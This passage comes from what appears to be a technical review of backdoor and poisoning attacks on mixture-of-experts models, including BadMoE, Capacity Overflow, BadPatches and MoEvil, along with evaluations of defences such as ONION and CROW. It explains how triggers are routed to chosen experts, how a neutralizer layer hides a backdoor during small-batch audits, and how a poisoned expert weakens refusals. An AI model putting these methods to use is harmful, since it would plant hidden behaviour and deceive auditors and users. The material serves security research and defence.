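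Copying the experts' output from a triggered run into a clean one would test this account more directly. If the attacker's answer then appeared, only the trigger's vector would still be needed. If it did not appear, the changes elsewhere in the model would also have to react to the trigger.

These tests are consistent with the success of the fixed trigger with all experts tuned. They concern a model already trained with BadMoE, which placed part of the backdoor in a few experts, so removing the changes to those experts breaks it. A different training method can put the backdoor elsewhere and work equally well. In the OLMoE experiment described in the previous section, training only the router, with every expert frozen, was enough to plant a backdoor.

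The tests also show that the bound only partly explains the attack. It correctly implies that the target experts cannot affect a token when their weight is zero. But forcing clean text to them gives them a large weight and still produces no attack, because the result depends on how the experts respond to the particular input.

### False activations

The infected experts are also active on another task. If ordinary text regularly reaches them, it might trigger the backdoor by accident and expose the attack.

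Wang, Pang and colleagues found one such false activation in 2,464 inputs on one model and none on the other two. This agrees with the forced-routing test, where clean text also reached the infected experts without producing the attacker's output. A rate of one in 2,464 would still produce about 400 unexplained answers in a million requests, but a user would have trouble telling them from ordinary mistakes, particularly on a classification task.

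### Limits on transfer and scale

The revised paper describes BadMoE as a white-box attack on a particular task and lists transfer and scale among its limits. The trigger depends on one model's router and on experts chosen for one task, so an attacker must repeat the search to target another model.

The backdoor tolerates some changes in how the victim uses the model. In the first version, a backdoor trained on short film reviews lost less than two percentage points of its success rate on long ones. On Mixtral, a reworded prompt left the success rate at 98.4% for film reviews but reduced it to 74.6% for news. BadNets' success rate fell to 9.6% and 3.5% under the same changes.

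That comparison probably exaggerates BadMoE's advantage. If the tests included positive reviews and sports news, as the earlier results suggest, a correct classifier that ignored the trigger should still have labelled about half of the reviews positive and a quarter of the news as sports. The BadNets model scored far below those rates, which means it often gave no recognizable label when given the new prompt. The test therefore measured how well each model followed unfamiliar instructions as well as how well its backdoor survived.

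The largest model tested is Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. A larger model takes more hardware to fine-tune, and each of the thousands of trigger tests requires running at least part of it. Having many small experts could make a precisely routed trigger more useful, but routing that depends more on context could make such a trigger harder to find. An attacker facing either difficulty could still use a fixed trigger word and ordinary poisoned data.

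## Backdoor experiments in vision models

Researchers have also planted backdoors in MoE models that classify images. BadPatches (Chan, te Lintelo and Picek, May 2025) poisons the training images, much as the text attacks poison training text. *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng, Xu and Ding, August 2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger works only while the model is processing a large batch, so a victim who tests the model on a few images at a time sees normal behaviour.

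### How image patches reach the experts

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels cut into 16 × 16 patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The model turns each patch into a vector, adds information about the patch's position, and passes the vectors through the same kinds of layers as a language model. V-MoE, the Google model described in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, routes each patch separately, so different parts of one picture can go to different experts.

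An attacker can influence the routing by changing a single patch. A bright square always in the same corner is a good candidate for the trigger, because the choice of expert in V-MoE's earlier layers correlated with a patch's location. The Google team suggests that experts in those layers may also respond to backgrounds, colours and basic shapes. In deeper layers, experts handled small groups of image classes.

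Chan and colleagues attacked patch-based MoE models, in which each expert processes only the highest-scoring patches of a picture. The placement of the trigger therefore matters. Suppose a picture has 64 patches and each expert takes 16. If the attacker spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture, a given expert never processes three quarters of the pattern. A bold mark on one patch reaches the expert whole if the router selects that patch. Training should make the router more likely to select it, because the marked patch is the only part of a poisoned picture that predicts the attacker's label.

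With visible triggers and a poisoning ratio of 2%, the attack success rate was as high as 100%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.0%. The attacker has to get the poisoned pictures and their false labels into the training data, but does not need to access the serving software or know what else is in a batch. Fine-tuning the model afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely.

These figures show that routing by patch does not protect a model, but they leave open whether it makes a model more vulnerable. An image classifier without experts may well learn the same association at a 2% poisoning ratio, since a small patch in the corner is the classic backdoor trigger for those models too.

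Zou and colleagues group BadPatches with BadMoE and argue that such attacks are easy to detect because the trigger makes the model compute abnormally. Their own trigger is also a bright square, which anyone looking at the pictures would notice just as easily. They try instead to hide the trigger's effect on the model during testing.

### A backdoor and a layer that cancels it

Hayes and colleagues used token dropping to degrade another user's answer, while Zou and colleagues used it to disable part of a model they had trained.

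In the attack, an early MoE layer learns the backdoor and a deeper one, the neutralizer, learns to cancel it. As long as enough tokens pass through the neutralizer's experts, the model classifies a triggered picture correctly. When many tokens skip those experts, the early layer's signal reaches the output and the model gives the label the attacker chose.

The attacker first pastes a bright 16-by-16-pixel square into the bottom-right corner of 20 to 25% of the training pictures and gives those pictures the target label. In V-MoE, the square covers exactly one of the 196 patches. The attacker then trains the experts of the early layer and the attention module just before them for 20 to 40 passes through the data, and freezes everything else, including the layer's router. Zou and colleagues explain that the poisoning ratio has to be high because so few parameters are being trained, though an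 attacker who runs the training can poison that many pictures.

As in BadMoE, retraining attention can change how tokens are routed even though the router is frozen. If triggered tokens all went to one expert, an auditor might notice, so the attacker adds the usual load-balancing loss to spread them across experts.

Next, the attacker trains the neutralizer. Only the experts in that layer change. A clean copy of the model serves as a reference, and the training penalizes differences between the two models' answers with the term

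T² · D_KL(σ(f(x)/T) ‖ σ(f\*(x)/T))

Here f(x) and f\*(x) are the raw class scores from the backdoored and clean models, and σ is the softmax function. The temperature T, set to 2, flattens both sets of probabilities so the less likely classes count for more. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match.

For example, ignoring the temperature and assuming only two classes, a clean model might give a triggered picture of a speed-limit sign a probability of 0.90 for "speed limit" and 0.10 for "stop". Before the neutralizer is trained, the backdoored model gives 0.05 and 0.95, and the divergence is about 2.0. If the neutralizer brings the probabilities back to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence falls to about 0.01.

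The neutralizer must also be fragile enough to fail when tokens are dropped. Zou and colleagues therefore freeze its router, because a trainable router might learn to concentrate the cancellation in a few tokens, which could then survive the dropping. They also monitor the difference between the backdoor's success rates at high and low capacity, and stop training when it starts to shrink.

An independent experiment supports putting the neutralizer deep in the network. The Google team replaced V-MoE's trained routers with random ones, one at a time. This did little harm in early layers but more in the last ones. The result suggests that deep layers depend more on the right tokens reaching the right experts, although the experiment did not involve a neutralizer.

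The final stage needs no training. The attacker writes code that allocates places in the neutralizer layer and lowers the capacity factor as the batch grows. In most tests, the factor was about 0.8 for batches of up to 32 images and about 0.3 for batches of 128. For large batches, the code also changes the dispatch order so that the tokens with the highest router scores lose their places first.

### What the workload changes

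Zou and colleagues say that large batches naturally activate the attack. The formula for expert capacity does not support this, because capacity grows in proportion to batch size.

A batch of 32 pictures has 6,272 patches. With eight experts, two choices per patch and V-MoE's definition of the capacity factor, a factor of 0.8 gives each expert 1,254 places. A batch of 128 pictures has four times as many patches, so at the same factor each expert would have about 5,018 places, and about the same share of choices would fail for lack of space. The attacker's code disables the neutralizer by cutting the factor to 0.3, which leaves each expert 1,882 places in the larger batch.

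The results agree with the arithmetic. On ImageNet-100, one of the two test datasets, the backdoor succeeded on 87.0% of triggered pictures in V-MoE with a capacity factor of about 0.3 and the altered order, whether the batch size was 64 or 128. The success rate in the second architecture was 83.6% at both sizes. At a factor of 0.8 with the standard order, the success rates in batches of up to 32 matched those in batches of 64. Workload is a trigger in this attack only because the supplied code reads the batch size and changes the settings.

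Tokens are also dropped in the quiet state, although Zou and colleagues write that expert capacity is effectively unlimited during a small-batch audit and that none are dropped. At a capacity factor of 0.8, the experts have room for at most 80% of the tokens' choices, so at least a fifth must fail. The formula in *Capacity Overflow* leaves out the number of experts each token chooses. If the software follows that formula literally, at least three fifths of the choices fail. The neutralizer evidently still works when some choices fail, and weakens gradually as more do.

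### Results on V-MoE and Swin-MoE

The experiments used two small models with eight experts per MoE layer. One was a 12-block V-MoE that uses two experts per token. The other was Swin-MoE, which computes attention within local windows of the image instead of across the whole image. ImageNet-100 contains photographs in 100 classes, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes. All figures are percentages.

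| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy before the attack | Clean accuracy after it | ASR, batch of 32 or fewer | ASR, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE, ImageNet-100 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 8.9 | 87.0 |
| V-MoE, GTSRB | 88.3 | 87.6 | 8.4 | 81.6 |
| Swin-MoE, ImageNet-100 | 83.3 | 82.3 | 3.1 | 83.6 |
| Swin-MoE, GTSRB | 95.6 | 95.0 | 8.5 | 76.1 |

The backdoor is therefore far more active in large batches than in small ones. Clean accuracy falls by at most 1.3 points. Swin-MoE needed a lower capacity factor, 0.2, on the traffic signs. Zou and colleagues attribute the model's resistance to its local windows, where neighbouring tokens partly make up for dropped ones.

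Dropping tokens also causes errors in a model without a backdoor, but those errors would be spread over many classes. In these experiments, the models assigned at least three quarters of the triggered pictures to a single class, so token dropping alone would not produce these success rates.

Zou and colleagues do not state which capacity factor and dispatch order they used to measure clean accuracy, which makes the figures harder to interpret. If they used the settings for small batches, the figures match the accuracy an auditor would see, and customers might experience lower accuracy whenever the server is busy. The loss may still be modest, since the low capacity affects only one layer and the dropped tokens keep their residual connection. But a noticeable loss under load would give the victim a reason to investigate the serving code.

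The results also depend on which layers hold the backdoor and the neutralizer. In a comparison on ImageNet-100, Zou and colleagues kept the backdoor in one early layer and tried the neutralizer in three deeper ones. The success rate after activation ranged from 86.8 to 93.8% for V-MoE and from 84.1 to 96.8% for Swin-MoE, while the success rate in the quiet state stayed between 1.1 and 4.2%. An attacker could do better than the main results by trying several placements. Zou and colleagues also state that the attack fails if the two layers swap places, but their published comparison doesn't test this, because the neutralizer is in the deeper layer in every combination.

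The motivating example is a self-driving car that samples its cameras more often at high speed, which enlarges the batch until the car mistakes a stop sign for an 80 km/h limit. The experiment tested the opposite mistake, with the stop sign as the target class that other traffic signs were misclassified as. Stopping by mistake on a fast road would also be dangerous.

The batch size fits the driving example less well. A car with eight cameras, each recording 30 frames a second, would take more than half a second to collect 128 frames, and a driving system can't wait that long to read a sign. A server that labels uploaded photographs in bulk is more likely to use batches of that size. An attacker with an ordinary account might create the necessary load there by uploading many pictures along with the triggered one, and would not need to know who else was using the service or where anyone's tokens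 were in the batch.

### The contribution of dispatch order

The quiet and active states differ in the capacity factor and in the order in which tokens are assigned places. Zou and colleagues separated the two effects by testing both orders at the same capacity factor, with batches of 64 images from ImageNet-100. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and "reversed" means that the model first drops the tokens with the highest router scores.

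| Capacity factor | V-MoE, standard order | V-MoE, reversed | Swin-MoE, standard order | Swin-MoE, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 93.8 | 97.2 | 81.3 | 96.8 |
| 0.30 | 69.4 | 87.0 | 42.0 | 83.6 |
| 0.50 | 36.8 | 55.3 | 16.6 | 63.0 |
| 0.80 | 8.9 | 14.8 | 3.1 | 34.3 |
| 1.05 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

On V-MoE, lowering the capacity factor accounts for most of the increase in success rate. Reducing the factor from 0.8 to 0.3 in the standard order raises the success rate by 60.5 percentage points, and reversing the order adds another 17.6. On Swin-MoE, the same reduction adds 38.9 points and the reversal adds 41.6. Without the reversal, the backdoor in Swin-MoE would fail more often than it succeeds at a capacity factor of 0.3.

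An attacker could avoid the unusual order by lowering the factor to 0.1, where the standard order gives 81.3% on Swin-MoE. At least nine tenths of the choices in that layer would then fail. Zou and colleagues report no clean accuracy for this setting.

The table also shows that if the reversed order applied at all batch sizes, Swin-MoE would give the attacker's answer on 34.3% of triggered pictures at a capacity factor of 0.8. The figure in the main results, which used the standard order for small batches, is 3.1%. This complicates the attack, because to reproduce the main results the supplied code has to change both the capacity and the order as the batch grows, and changing the order has no obvious purpose in a legitimate program.

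### An attacker who supplies the code

This design assumes a supply-chain attacker who publishes a model on a site such as Hugging Face. The victim downloads it, tests it in small batches, and deploys it with the provider's recommended software. The attack therefore requires the victim to accept the weights, the code that allocates places in the experts, and the capacity settings.

Someone who can supply all of these could more simply add a few lines of code that check for a large batch and a bright square in the corner, then return "stop". This backdoor would need no poisoned training and would work nearly every time. The code could also copy answers to the attacker, as the altered models of Küchler and colleagues do.

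Zou and colleagues answer, in effect, that their settings look ordinary. The capacity factor is a standard option in published vision models, operators already lower it to save computation, and the dispatch order varies between programs. A reviewer would probably recognize code that tests for a bright square as malicious. Code that adjusts capacity contains neither the trigger nor the target class, which are hidden in the weights, so this attack has an advantage over the simpler backdoor if the victim reads the code.

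Some of the settings are more ordinary than others. Low capacity is well documented. The Google team ran already trained V-MoE models at capacity factors of 0.6 to 0.8 to reduce computation, and found that they remained competitive with a model without experts even when they processed only 15 to 30% of the patches. *Tutel* (2022), a paper on MoE software that Zou and colleagues cite as the source of Swin-MoE, routinely lists separate capacity factors for training and for use.

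A capacity factor that falls automatically with batch size in only one layer is less common. An operator who wants to save computation would normally reduce capacity in every MoE layer. V-MoE has six MoE layers in these experiments, one in every second block, so restricting one saves little, and a careful reviewer might ask why the restriction is there.

The reversed order is the hardest choice to justify. Google's results at low capacity depend on batch prioritized routing, which gives places to the highest-scoring tokens first. Performance was much worse with the standard order, particularly at capacity factors of 0.5 and below. When each token chooses two experts, a factor of 0.5 leaves one place per token, and below that some tokens must lose both experts. The attack combines this low capacity with the opposite priority, dropping the tokens that Google's method would keep. In the code,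 however, the two methods may differ only in the direction of a sort, so a reviewer could overlook the change, and an attacker who was caught could call it a bug.

If the victim loads the weights into their own software, with a fixed capacity factor of 1.05 and the standard order, the backdoor succeeds on only 2.7% of triggered pictures in V-MoE and 1.1% in Swin-MoE. But a victim who independently chose a factor of 0.3 to save money might activate it without any malicious code. V-MoE's 69.4% success rate in the standard order suggests how serious this could be, although only the neutralizer layer had low capacity in that test. If every layer did, the early layer might drop the triggered patch, which would weaken the backdoor. Google's order would probably help the victim, because it keeps the tokens whose loss does most to disable the neutralizer. Zou and colleagues tested neither case.

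They suggest another way to change the settings without supplying the code. The capacity factor is stored in memory while the model runs, and an attacker might lower it on the victim's machine using Rowhammer, a technique that can flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. They did not test this, and the attacker would need to run a program on the same hardware. Changing only the capacity factor would leave the dispatch order unchanged, so the success rates would probably be closer to 69.4% and 42.0% than to the main results.

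Zou and colleagues tried standard detectors, which did not identify the backdoor. However, they ran the detectors only in the quiet state, as they assume a victim would.

### Larger models and language models

Both tested models are small. Google's largest V-MoE has 14.7 billion parameters, 32 experts per MoE layer, and 90.35% accuracy on the full 1,000-class ImageNet task. The V-MoE in the attack experiments had eight experts and 76.0% accuracy on 100 classes before the attack. The additional layers after the neutralizer in a larger model might cancel or amplify the backdoor's signal, and the experiments don't show which is more likely.

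Zou and colleagues did not test language models. They argue that the weakness applies to any MoE model that drops tokens, but that an attack on text would need a different trigger and a separate study of how the software controls capacity. Some language-model software does not expose the relevant settings, or gives them a different meaning. The attack cannot work on language models that now run without capacity limits, but proposals such as that of He and colleagues would introduce those limits if operators adopted them.

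## Poisoning one expert in a model assembled from several

BadSwitch and BadMoE assume the attacker trains the whole model. An attacker who supplies only one expert can also do damage if the victim assembles an MoE model from language models that other people trained. Kim, Na and colleagues, in *MoEvil* (2025), combined one poisoned model with three clean ones. The assembled model gave harmful answers to 79% of a standard set of dangerous requests, compared with less than 1% when all four models were clean.

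Unlike a backdoor, this attack has no trigger. It weakens the model's refusals for every user.

### How a builder joins separate models

Researchers at Meta described the construction in *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024). They made three copies of Llama-2 7B, a model without experts, and trained them separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. The feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original became the four experts in each layer of the combined model. The researchers averaged the attention layers, added a new router to each layer, and trained the combined model on another 80 billion tokens.

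A version that needs less training freezes the experts and trains only the router. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that 5% of their fine-tuning data was enough to train the router this way. Because the builder never changes the experts' weights, anything a contributor put into them stays there.

The builder can also download the parts instead of training them. Hugging Face hosts many models, each fine-tuned for one subject, and the program MergeKit can join them. An attacker can publish a model that is good at mathematics and wait for someone to use it as an expert. The attacker controls neither the router nor the other experts, and may never learn who the victim is.

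In ordinary model merging, the builder adds up the weight changes of several fine-tuned models and uses no router. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) and *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) study merged models with one malicious contributor. If the builder mixes four models equally, the attacker's changes affect every token at a quarter of their strength. In an assembled MoE model, the poisoned expert's weights stay intact but affect only the tokens that the router sends to it.

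### Why a harmful expert fades, and how MoEvil counters this

The attacker in *MoEvil* knows that the builder will turn each model's feed-forward layers into experts, but not how the router works or how the builder will train it. In each experiment, all four experts come from the same base model, so the attacker must also guess the base correctly. This is probably not hard, since many models are built from a few popular ones.

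A poisoned expert loses influence in two ways. First, the layer mixes its output with that of clean experts, which favour refusal. If the router gives the poisoned expert a weight of 0.3 and a clean one 0.7, the clean output counts for more than twice as much. Second, the builder trains the router on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding, so it doesn't learn to choose the poisoned expert for harmful requests.

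Kim and colleagues counter the mixing with preference training, which normally teaches a model to favour safe answers over harmful ones. They instead train the expert to favour harmful answers, strongly enough that some of the effect remains after mixing.

To influence the routing, the attacker trains the mathematics model so that its internal vectors at the start of a harmful answer resemble those of its mathematical solutions. The router receives only such vectors, so when the builder trains it to send mathematics to the mathematics expert, it also tends to send the openings of harmful answers there. The opening matters most because a model that has begun to comply usually continues, whichever experts process the later tokens.

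In the assembled model, these vectors also depend on the clean experts in earlier layers and on the attention layers, which all the experts share. Kim and colleagues do not say which model's attention layers they used, or whether they averaged them. This choice could affect the results, because the disguise should carry over better if the builder keeps more of the attacker's attention layers.

### Safety and task scores

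Kim and colleagues used two base models with about three billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They turned each base model into four experts, for mathematics, coding, commonsense reasoning and medicine, and joined the four into a model of about 10 billion parameters that uses two experts per token. They trained only the router and poisoned only the mathematics expert.

The table compares MoEvil with two simpler attacks. Harmfulness is the percentage of 520 dangerous requests whose answers another model classified as harmful. The task score is the assembled model's result on each subject as a percentage of the clean specialist's, averaged over the four subjects.

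| Base model | Poisoning method | Harmful answers, expert alone | Harmful answers, assembled model | Task score, assembled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.0 | 0.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama | Reversed preference training only | 96.7 | 0.8 | 96.1 |
| Llama | Fine-tuning on harmful answers | 96.2 | 51.9 | 95.3 |
| Llama | MoEvil | 96.5 | 79.4 | 96.4 |
| Qwen | None | 0.4 | 2.5 | 97.7 |
| Qwen | Reversed preference training only | 98.5 | 6.2 | 95.3 |
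| Qwen | Fine-tuning on harmful answers | 98.1 | 35.2 | 96.2 |
| Qwen | MoEvil | 98.3 | 64.0 | 95.2 |

All three methods make the expert almost completely unsafe, but their effects differ greatly once the expert is part of a larger model. The poisoned experts remained good at mathematics, scoring 80.1% against 80.8% for Llama and 82.3% against 82.5% for Qwen. Only the assembled Qwen model's coding score fell noticeably, from 70.1% to 63.4%, which is 11 fewer of the test's 164 problems solved. Under the simpler attacks, it solved 12 and 6 fewer.

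MoEvil does not hide the expert's behaviour. A builder who tested the downloaded expert on the same 520 requests would get harmful answers to nearly all of them. Kim and colleagues reply that many useful public models are already unsafe, and that rejecting them all would leave builders with fewer capable experts. The attack therefore mainly threatens builders who skip safety tests, or who accept an unsafe expert because they expect the clean experts to outweigh it.

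### How much depends on the router

Kim and colleagues measured the weight that the router gave the poisoned expert over the first four tokens of harmful answers. The weight was much higher than in the clean model, especially in the middle layers, and its average exceeded 0.33 in 11 of 28 layers. They write that such a weight guarantees the expert a place in the top two. This is true for a single token, because three weights that sum to one cannot all exceed a third. But an average of 0.33 could come from high weights on some tokens and zero on others.

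Changing one part of the attack at a time gave these results on the Llama model:

| Variant | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Full attack on the mathematics expert | 79.4 |
| Without reversed preference training | 55.2 |
| Disguising the whole harmful answer instead of its opening | 36.5 |
| Poisoning the coding expert instead | 90.4 |
| Poisoning the commonsense expert instead | 15.4 |
| Poisoning the medical expert instead | 4.6 |
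| Adding two more clean experts | 54.6 |

The attack's effect depends most on which expert is poisoned. The commonsense and medical experts had learned to answer with a single letter, while the mathematics and coding experts wrote explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that the router is less likely to send a long harmful answer to an expert trained on single letters. If so, poisoning such an expert does little harm because the router rarely uses it for those answers. They did not test this directly by disabling the poisoned expert in the assembled model, a test that Wang and colleagues ran for BadMoE.

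The expert must also stay good at its task, or the router will learn to use it less. In *When MoE Meets Blockchain*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured this in small image classifiers with ten experts on separate machines, three of them malicious. The malicious machines sometimes added random noise to their experts. When they did this during the router's training, the router used those experts much less. When they started after training, the router could no longer adapt and kept sending those experts many images. MoEvil poisons its expert before the router is trained, so it has to keep the damage to the task small. When Kim and colleagues made the disguise stronger, the assembled model became less harmful, which they attribute to the expert becoming slightly worse at mathematics.

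Zhu and colleagues propose having several machines compute each expert's output and accepting the majority result. This defeats tampering by a minority of machines but adds delay. It would not stop MoEvil, because honest machines would all compute the same harmful output from the poisoned weights.

Switching to a router that picks one expert by sampling lowered MoEvil's harmfulness to 32.9% on Llama but raised it to 85.8% on Qwen. Kim and colleagues attribute the Llama result to this router's nearly even use of experts, but that doesn't explain why the same router made Qwen more vulnerable.

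The simpler attacks were even less predictable. Reversed preference training alone produced 0.8% harmful answers with all four Llama experts, but 58.5% when the builder left out the clean coding expert. The same change reduced the rate for fine-tuning on harmful answers from 51.9% to 3.7%. MoEvil's rate stayed between 69% and 83% in the three combinations of three experts that the researchers tried. They reported no repeated training runs, so noise may account for some of the variation. Still, the results suggest that a builder could accidentally produce an unsafe model by including an ordinary unsafe expert in the wrong combination.

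### Defences and what survived them

Kim and colleagues first used their own attack method as a defence, training the coding expert to refuse harmful requests and disguising its refusals as code so that the router would favour it. The share of harmful answers fell from 79.4% to 29.8% under MoEvil and from 51.9% to 0.6% under harmful fine-tuning, while task scores barely changed. The test favoured the defender, who knew the attack method and trained on the same harmful requests as the attacker.

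They also safety-trained the assembled model with the experts frozen, so that only the router could change. This removed most of the harm when one expert was poisoned but was largely ineffective with two or more, probably because the router had too few safe experts to choose from. The paper's warning that safety training "fails to fully mitigate these risks" therefore rests mainly on cases with several poisoned experts, although its threat model allows only one.

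Training the experts in four of the middle layers as well greatly reduced the harm, even with two or three poisoned experts, but it multiplied the number of trainable parameters by 3,512, from about 344,000 to 1.2 billion. Kim and colleagues present this as a basic trade-off between safety and efficiency. The extra training matters to someone assembling a model on a single machine, but 1.2 billion parameters is about an eighth of the model, and a company that already does safety training could probably handle it.

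Some builders may already use part of the defence. Morrison and colleagues included a safety expert in their model and trained the router on examples from every subject, including safety, whereas the router in *MoEvil* was trained without safety examples. Adding the safety expert raised their model's safety score from 74.9 to 94.0. But Morrison's team trained every expert themselves, so their result does not show how well a safety expert would compete with a poisoned one.

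Training only the router leaves the harmful expert in the model. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) does this on purpose, keeping unsafe modules for the knowledge they contain and steering the output towards safe answers. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) trains selected experts to refuse, and trains the router to treat adversarial prompts like harmful prompts the model already refuses. The second approach should keep the model safer if someone later changes the routing, because it also repairs some of the experts.

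*Branch-Train-MiX* jointly trains the combined model for a long time after assembly, which might also weaken the poison. Kim and colleagues trained their router on only about 5,000 examples and did not test a longer procedure.

### Contributors who also supply the routing

Some newer designs give contributors more control than the attacker has in *MoEvil*. In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), each organisation with private data trains its own expert alongside a frozen public one, as well as the row of the router's matrix that scores its expert. The builder stacks these rows to form the router, so no joint training is required.

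A dishonest contributor could submit a row that gives its expert high scores on text outside the expert's subject, and would then not need MoEvil's disguise. Shi and colleagues did not test this. Their design includes a penalty that keeps contributed experts from receiving too many tokens and an optional round of router training on public data, either of which might limit the damage. The builder can also remove an expert by deleting its row, without retraining, so it would take little work to run a safety test with each expert removed in turn and find one responsible for harmful answers.

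The same question arises with small LoRA adapters, which people share as a cheap way to customise a model. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues argue that users are more willing to try an unknown adapter than an unknown model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports their findings that an adapter fused with a malicious one keeps both its useful skill and the backdoor, and that existing defences did not work. Fusion, like weight merging, has no router to control when the malicious part applies.

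Other systems do select among adapters. *LoRA-Mixer* (Li and colleagues, 2026) can train a router over frozen adapters from public repositories, which closely matches the conditions of *MoEvil*. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) needs no router training. It summarises each adapter as a vector and sends each query to the adapters whose vectors match it best. If contributors supply those vectors, they also influence when the system selects their adapters. *LoRAWeaver* warns that the vectors may reveal something about the text used to compute them, but does not test malicious ones. None of this work measures how often a router would select a poisoned adapter.

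### How common assembled models are

Most large MoE models are not exposed to this attack, because their developers train the experts and the router together, which Shi and colleagues describe as the standard method. Kim and colleagues cite Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-1 to show how widely companies use MoE, but their results do not apply to a model such as DeepSeek-V3, whose developers did not assemble it from experts trained by strangers.

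The assembled models in these studies are much smaller. *FlexOlmo* reaches 37 billion parameters, about a fortieth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total. None of the studies reports how many assembled models are in use, but people other than the method's inventors have adopted it. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes how Danish Foundation Models, a Danish-language AI project, adapted *FlexOlmo* by replacing most of the full-sized experts with low-rank adapters. The best version outperformed a comparable model with full-sized experts while using less than a third of the parameters.

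The Danish project aims to let hospitals, universities and public bodies benefit from models trained on data they cannot share. The builder of such a model cannot inspect the data behind an expert, but would know who supplied it. The project also aims to let users download only the experts they need. That would make safety testing harder, because ten optional experts allow more than a thousand combinations, and in Kim's tests leaving out one clean expert made a safe model unsafe.

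## Tests of defences and audits against routing backdoors

BadMoE, BadSwitch, BadPatches and Capacity Overflow each tested defences against the attack they introduced. Most of the defences failed, but researchers presenting an attack have little reason to adjust a defence until it works, and some of the tests favoured the attack.

A defender's options depend on their access to the model. Anyone who sends text to a model can filter the text first. A firm that has the checkpoint, the file that holds the model's weights, can also retrain, prune or scan the model. If the firm also has a trusted copy of the model the attacker started from, it can compare the two to look for changes.

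### Filtering the text

ONION filters out words that don't fit their surroundings. It deletes each word in turn and uses a small language model to measure how far the text's perplexity falls. Suppose a review has a perplexity of 400. If deleting "film" raises it to 420 but deleting "qz7" lowers it to 150, ONION removes "qz7" before the main model reads the review.

Wang and colleagues, who invented BadMoE, tested ONION on Mixtral models with a backdoor that adds an insult to the answer. ONION reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a BadNets backdoor with the fixed trigger "Bad Magic" from 97.5% to 36.5%, but reduced BadMoE's only from 100% to 96.0%.

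This was a test against a prepared attacker, since BadMoE's search favours triggers that keep the text's perplexity close to normal. The search measures perplexity with GPT-2, the small model ONION also normally uses. Ordinary prompts had an average perplexity of 260. "Bad Magic" raised this to about 770, and BadMoE's trigger raised it to 329 on Mixtral and 435 on OLMoE. In a further comparison, ONION cut BadMoE's ASR by 1 point on Mixtral and by 18.5 points on OLMoE, where the trigger had raised perplexity more.

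The choice of experts contributes little to this resistance. When Wang and colleagues trained every expert instead of two, ONION cut the ASR of the optimized trigger by 3 points on Mixtral and 17 on OLMoE. It cut the ASR of the fixed trigger by 56 to 62 points whichever experts they trained. An attacker could therefore probably also evade ONION on a model without experts by choosing a trigger that reads naturally. ONION also deletes useful words. On prompts without a trigger, it lowered the average helpfulness of the answers, which another model scored out of 10, from 5.89 to 5.08.

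Zhao and colleagues tested the ONION filter against BadSwitch on Switch Transformer. The attack success rate fell by 5 to 26 points, to 94.1% on news, 79.2% on film reviews, 70.0% on web text and 65.0% on question answering. They did not test the filter against other attacks for comparison. The 11-point drop on film reviews is smaller than the variation between passes in their training run.

BadSwitch's trigger may have a part that ONION can't easily delete. In one example, the attacker inserts optimized words and also replaces every Latin "o" with its Cyrillic look-alike. If the test inputs also had their letters replaced, removing a few words would leave most of the altered letters in place. A filter that converts look-alike letters back to Latin ones would undo the replacement with little computation.

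### Retraining and pruning the model

With the checkpoint, a defender can try to damage the backdoor without finding it. Wang and colleagues tested five such methods on Mixtral:

- Clean fine-tuning continues the training on examples without a trigger.
- Pruning removes weights that contribute little to ordinary text.
- Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, in this case 4 bits.
- Changed decoding alters how the model picks each next token.
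- CROW relies on the tendency of triggers to make a token's vector change abruptly between layers, and fine-tunes the model to keep those changes smooth.

The table gives the ASR, in percent, after each defence. VPI and Sleeper are ordinary backdoors with fixed triggers at the start of the prompt.

| Defence | BadNets, "Bad Magic" | VPI, "OpenAI" | Sleeper, "Current year" | BadMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
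| None | 97.5 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 90.0 | 76.0 | 86.5 | 98.5 |
| Pruning | 82.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 85.5 |
| Quantization | 97.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Changed decoding | 94.5 | 95.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| CROW | 34.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |

BadMoE also survived longer fine-tuning. Its ASR was still 92.5% after three passes of LoRA training on 4,000 clean examples. Wang and colleagues did not test fine-tuning of all the weights.

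They suggest that BadMoE survives because clean text rarely reaches the infected experts, so clean training hardly changes them. This might help explain why fine-tuning was weak against all four backdoors, but it can't explain why BadMoE did best, because the other three attacks trained the same experts. The difference must come from the trigger, unless it is noise, which is possible because the table covers one training run per attack. None of these five defences was tested against a version of BadMoE trained specifically to survive it.

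Zhao and colleagues retrained part of the BadSwitch model on clean data. The attack success rate fell by 7 to 16 points, to between 68.1% and 92.6%. Accuracy on the two generation tasks also fell, by 16 to 17 points, and on question answering it fell by more than the attack success rate did.

*BadPatches* (te Lintelo, Chan and Picek, 2025) tested fine-pruning on image models. This defence removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, in case they contain the backdoor, and then briefly fine-tunes the model to restore its accuracy. The researchers attacked V-MoE with small squares in the most prominent parts of 0.1% of the training images, and compared this with a single square in a fixed corner. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then ASR, in percent.

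| Stage of the defence | Fixed corner square | BadPatches |
|---|---|---|
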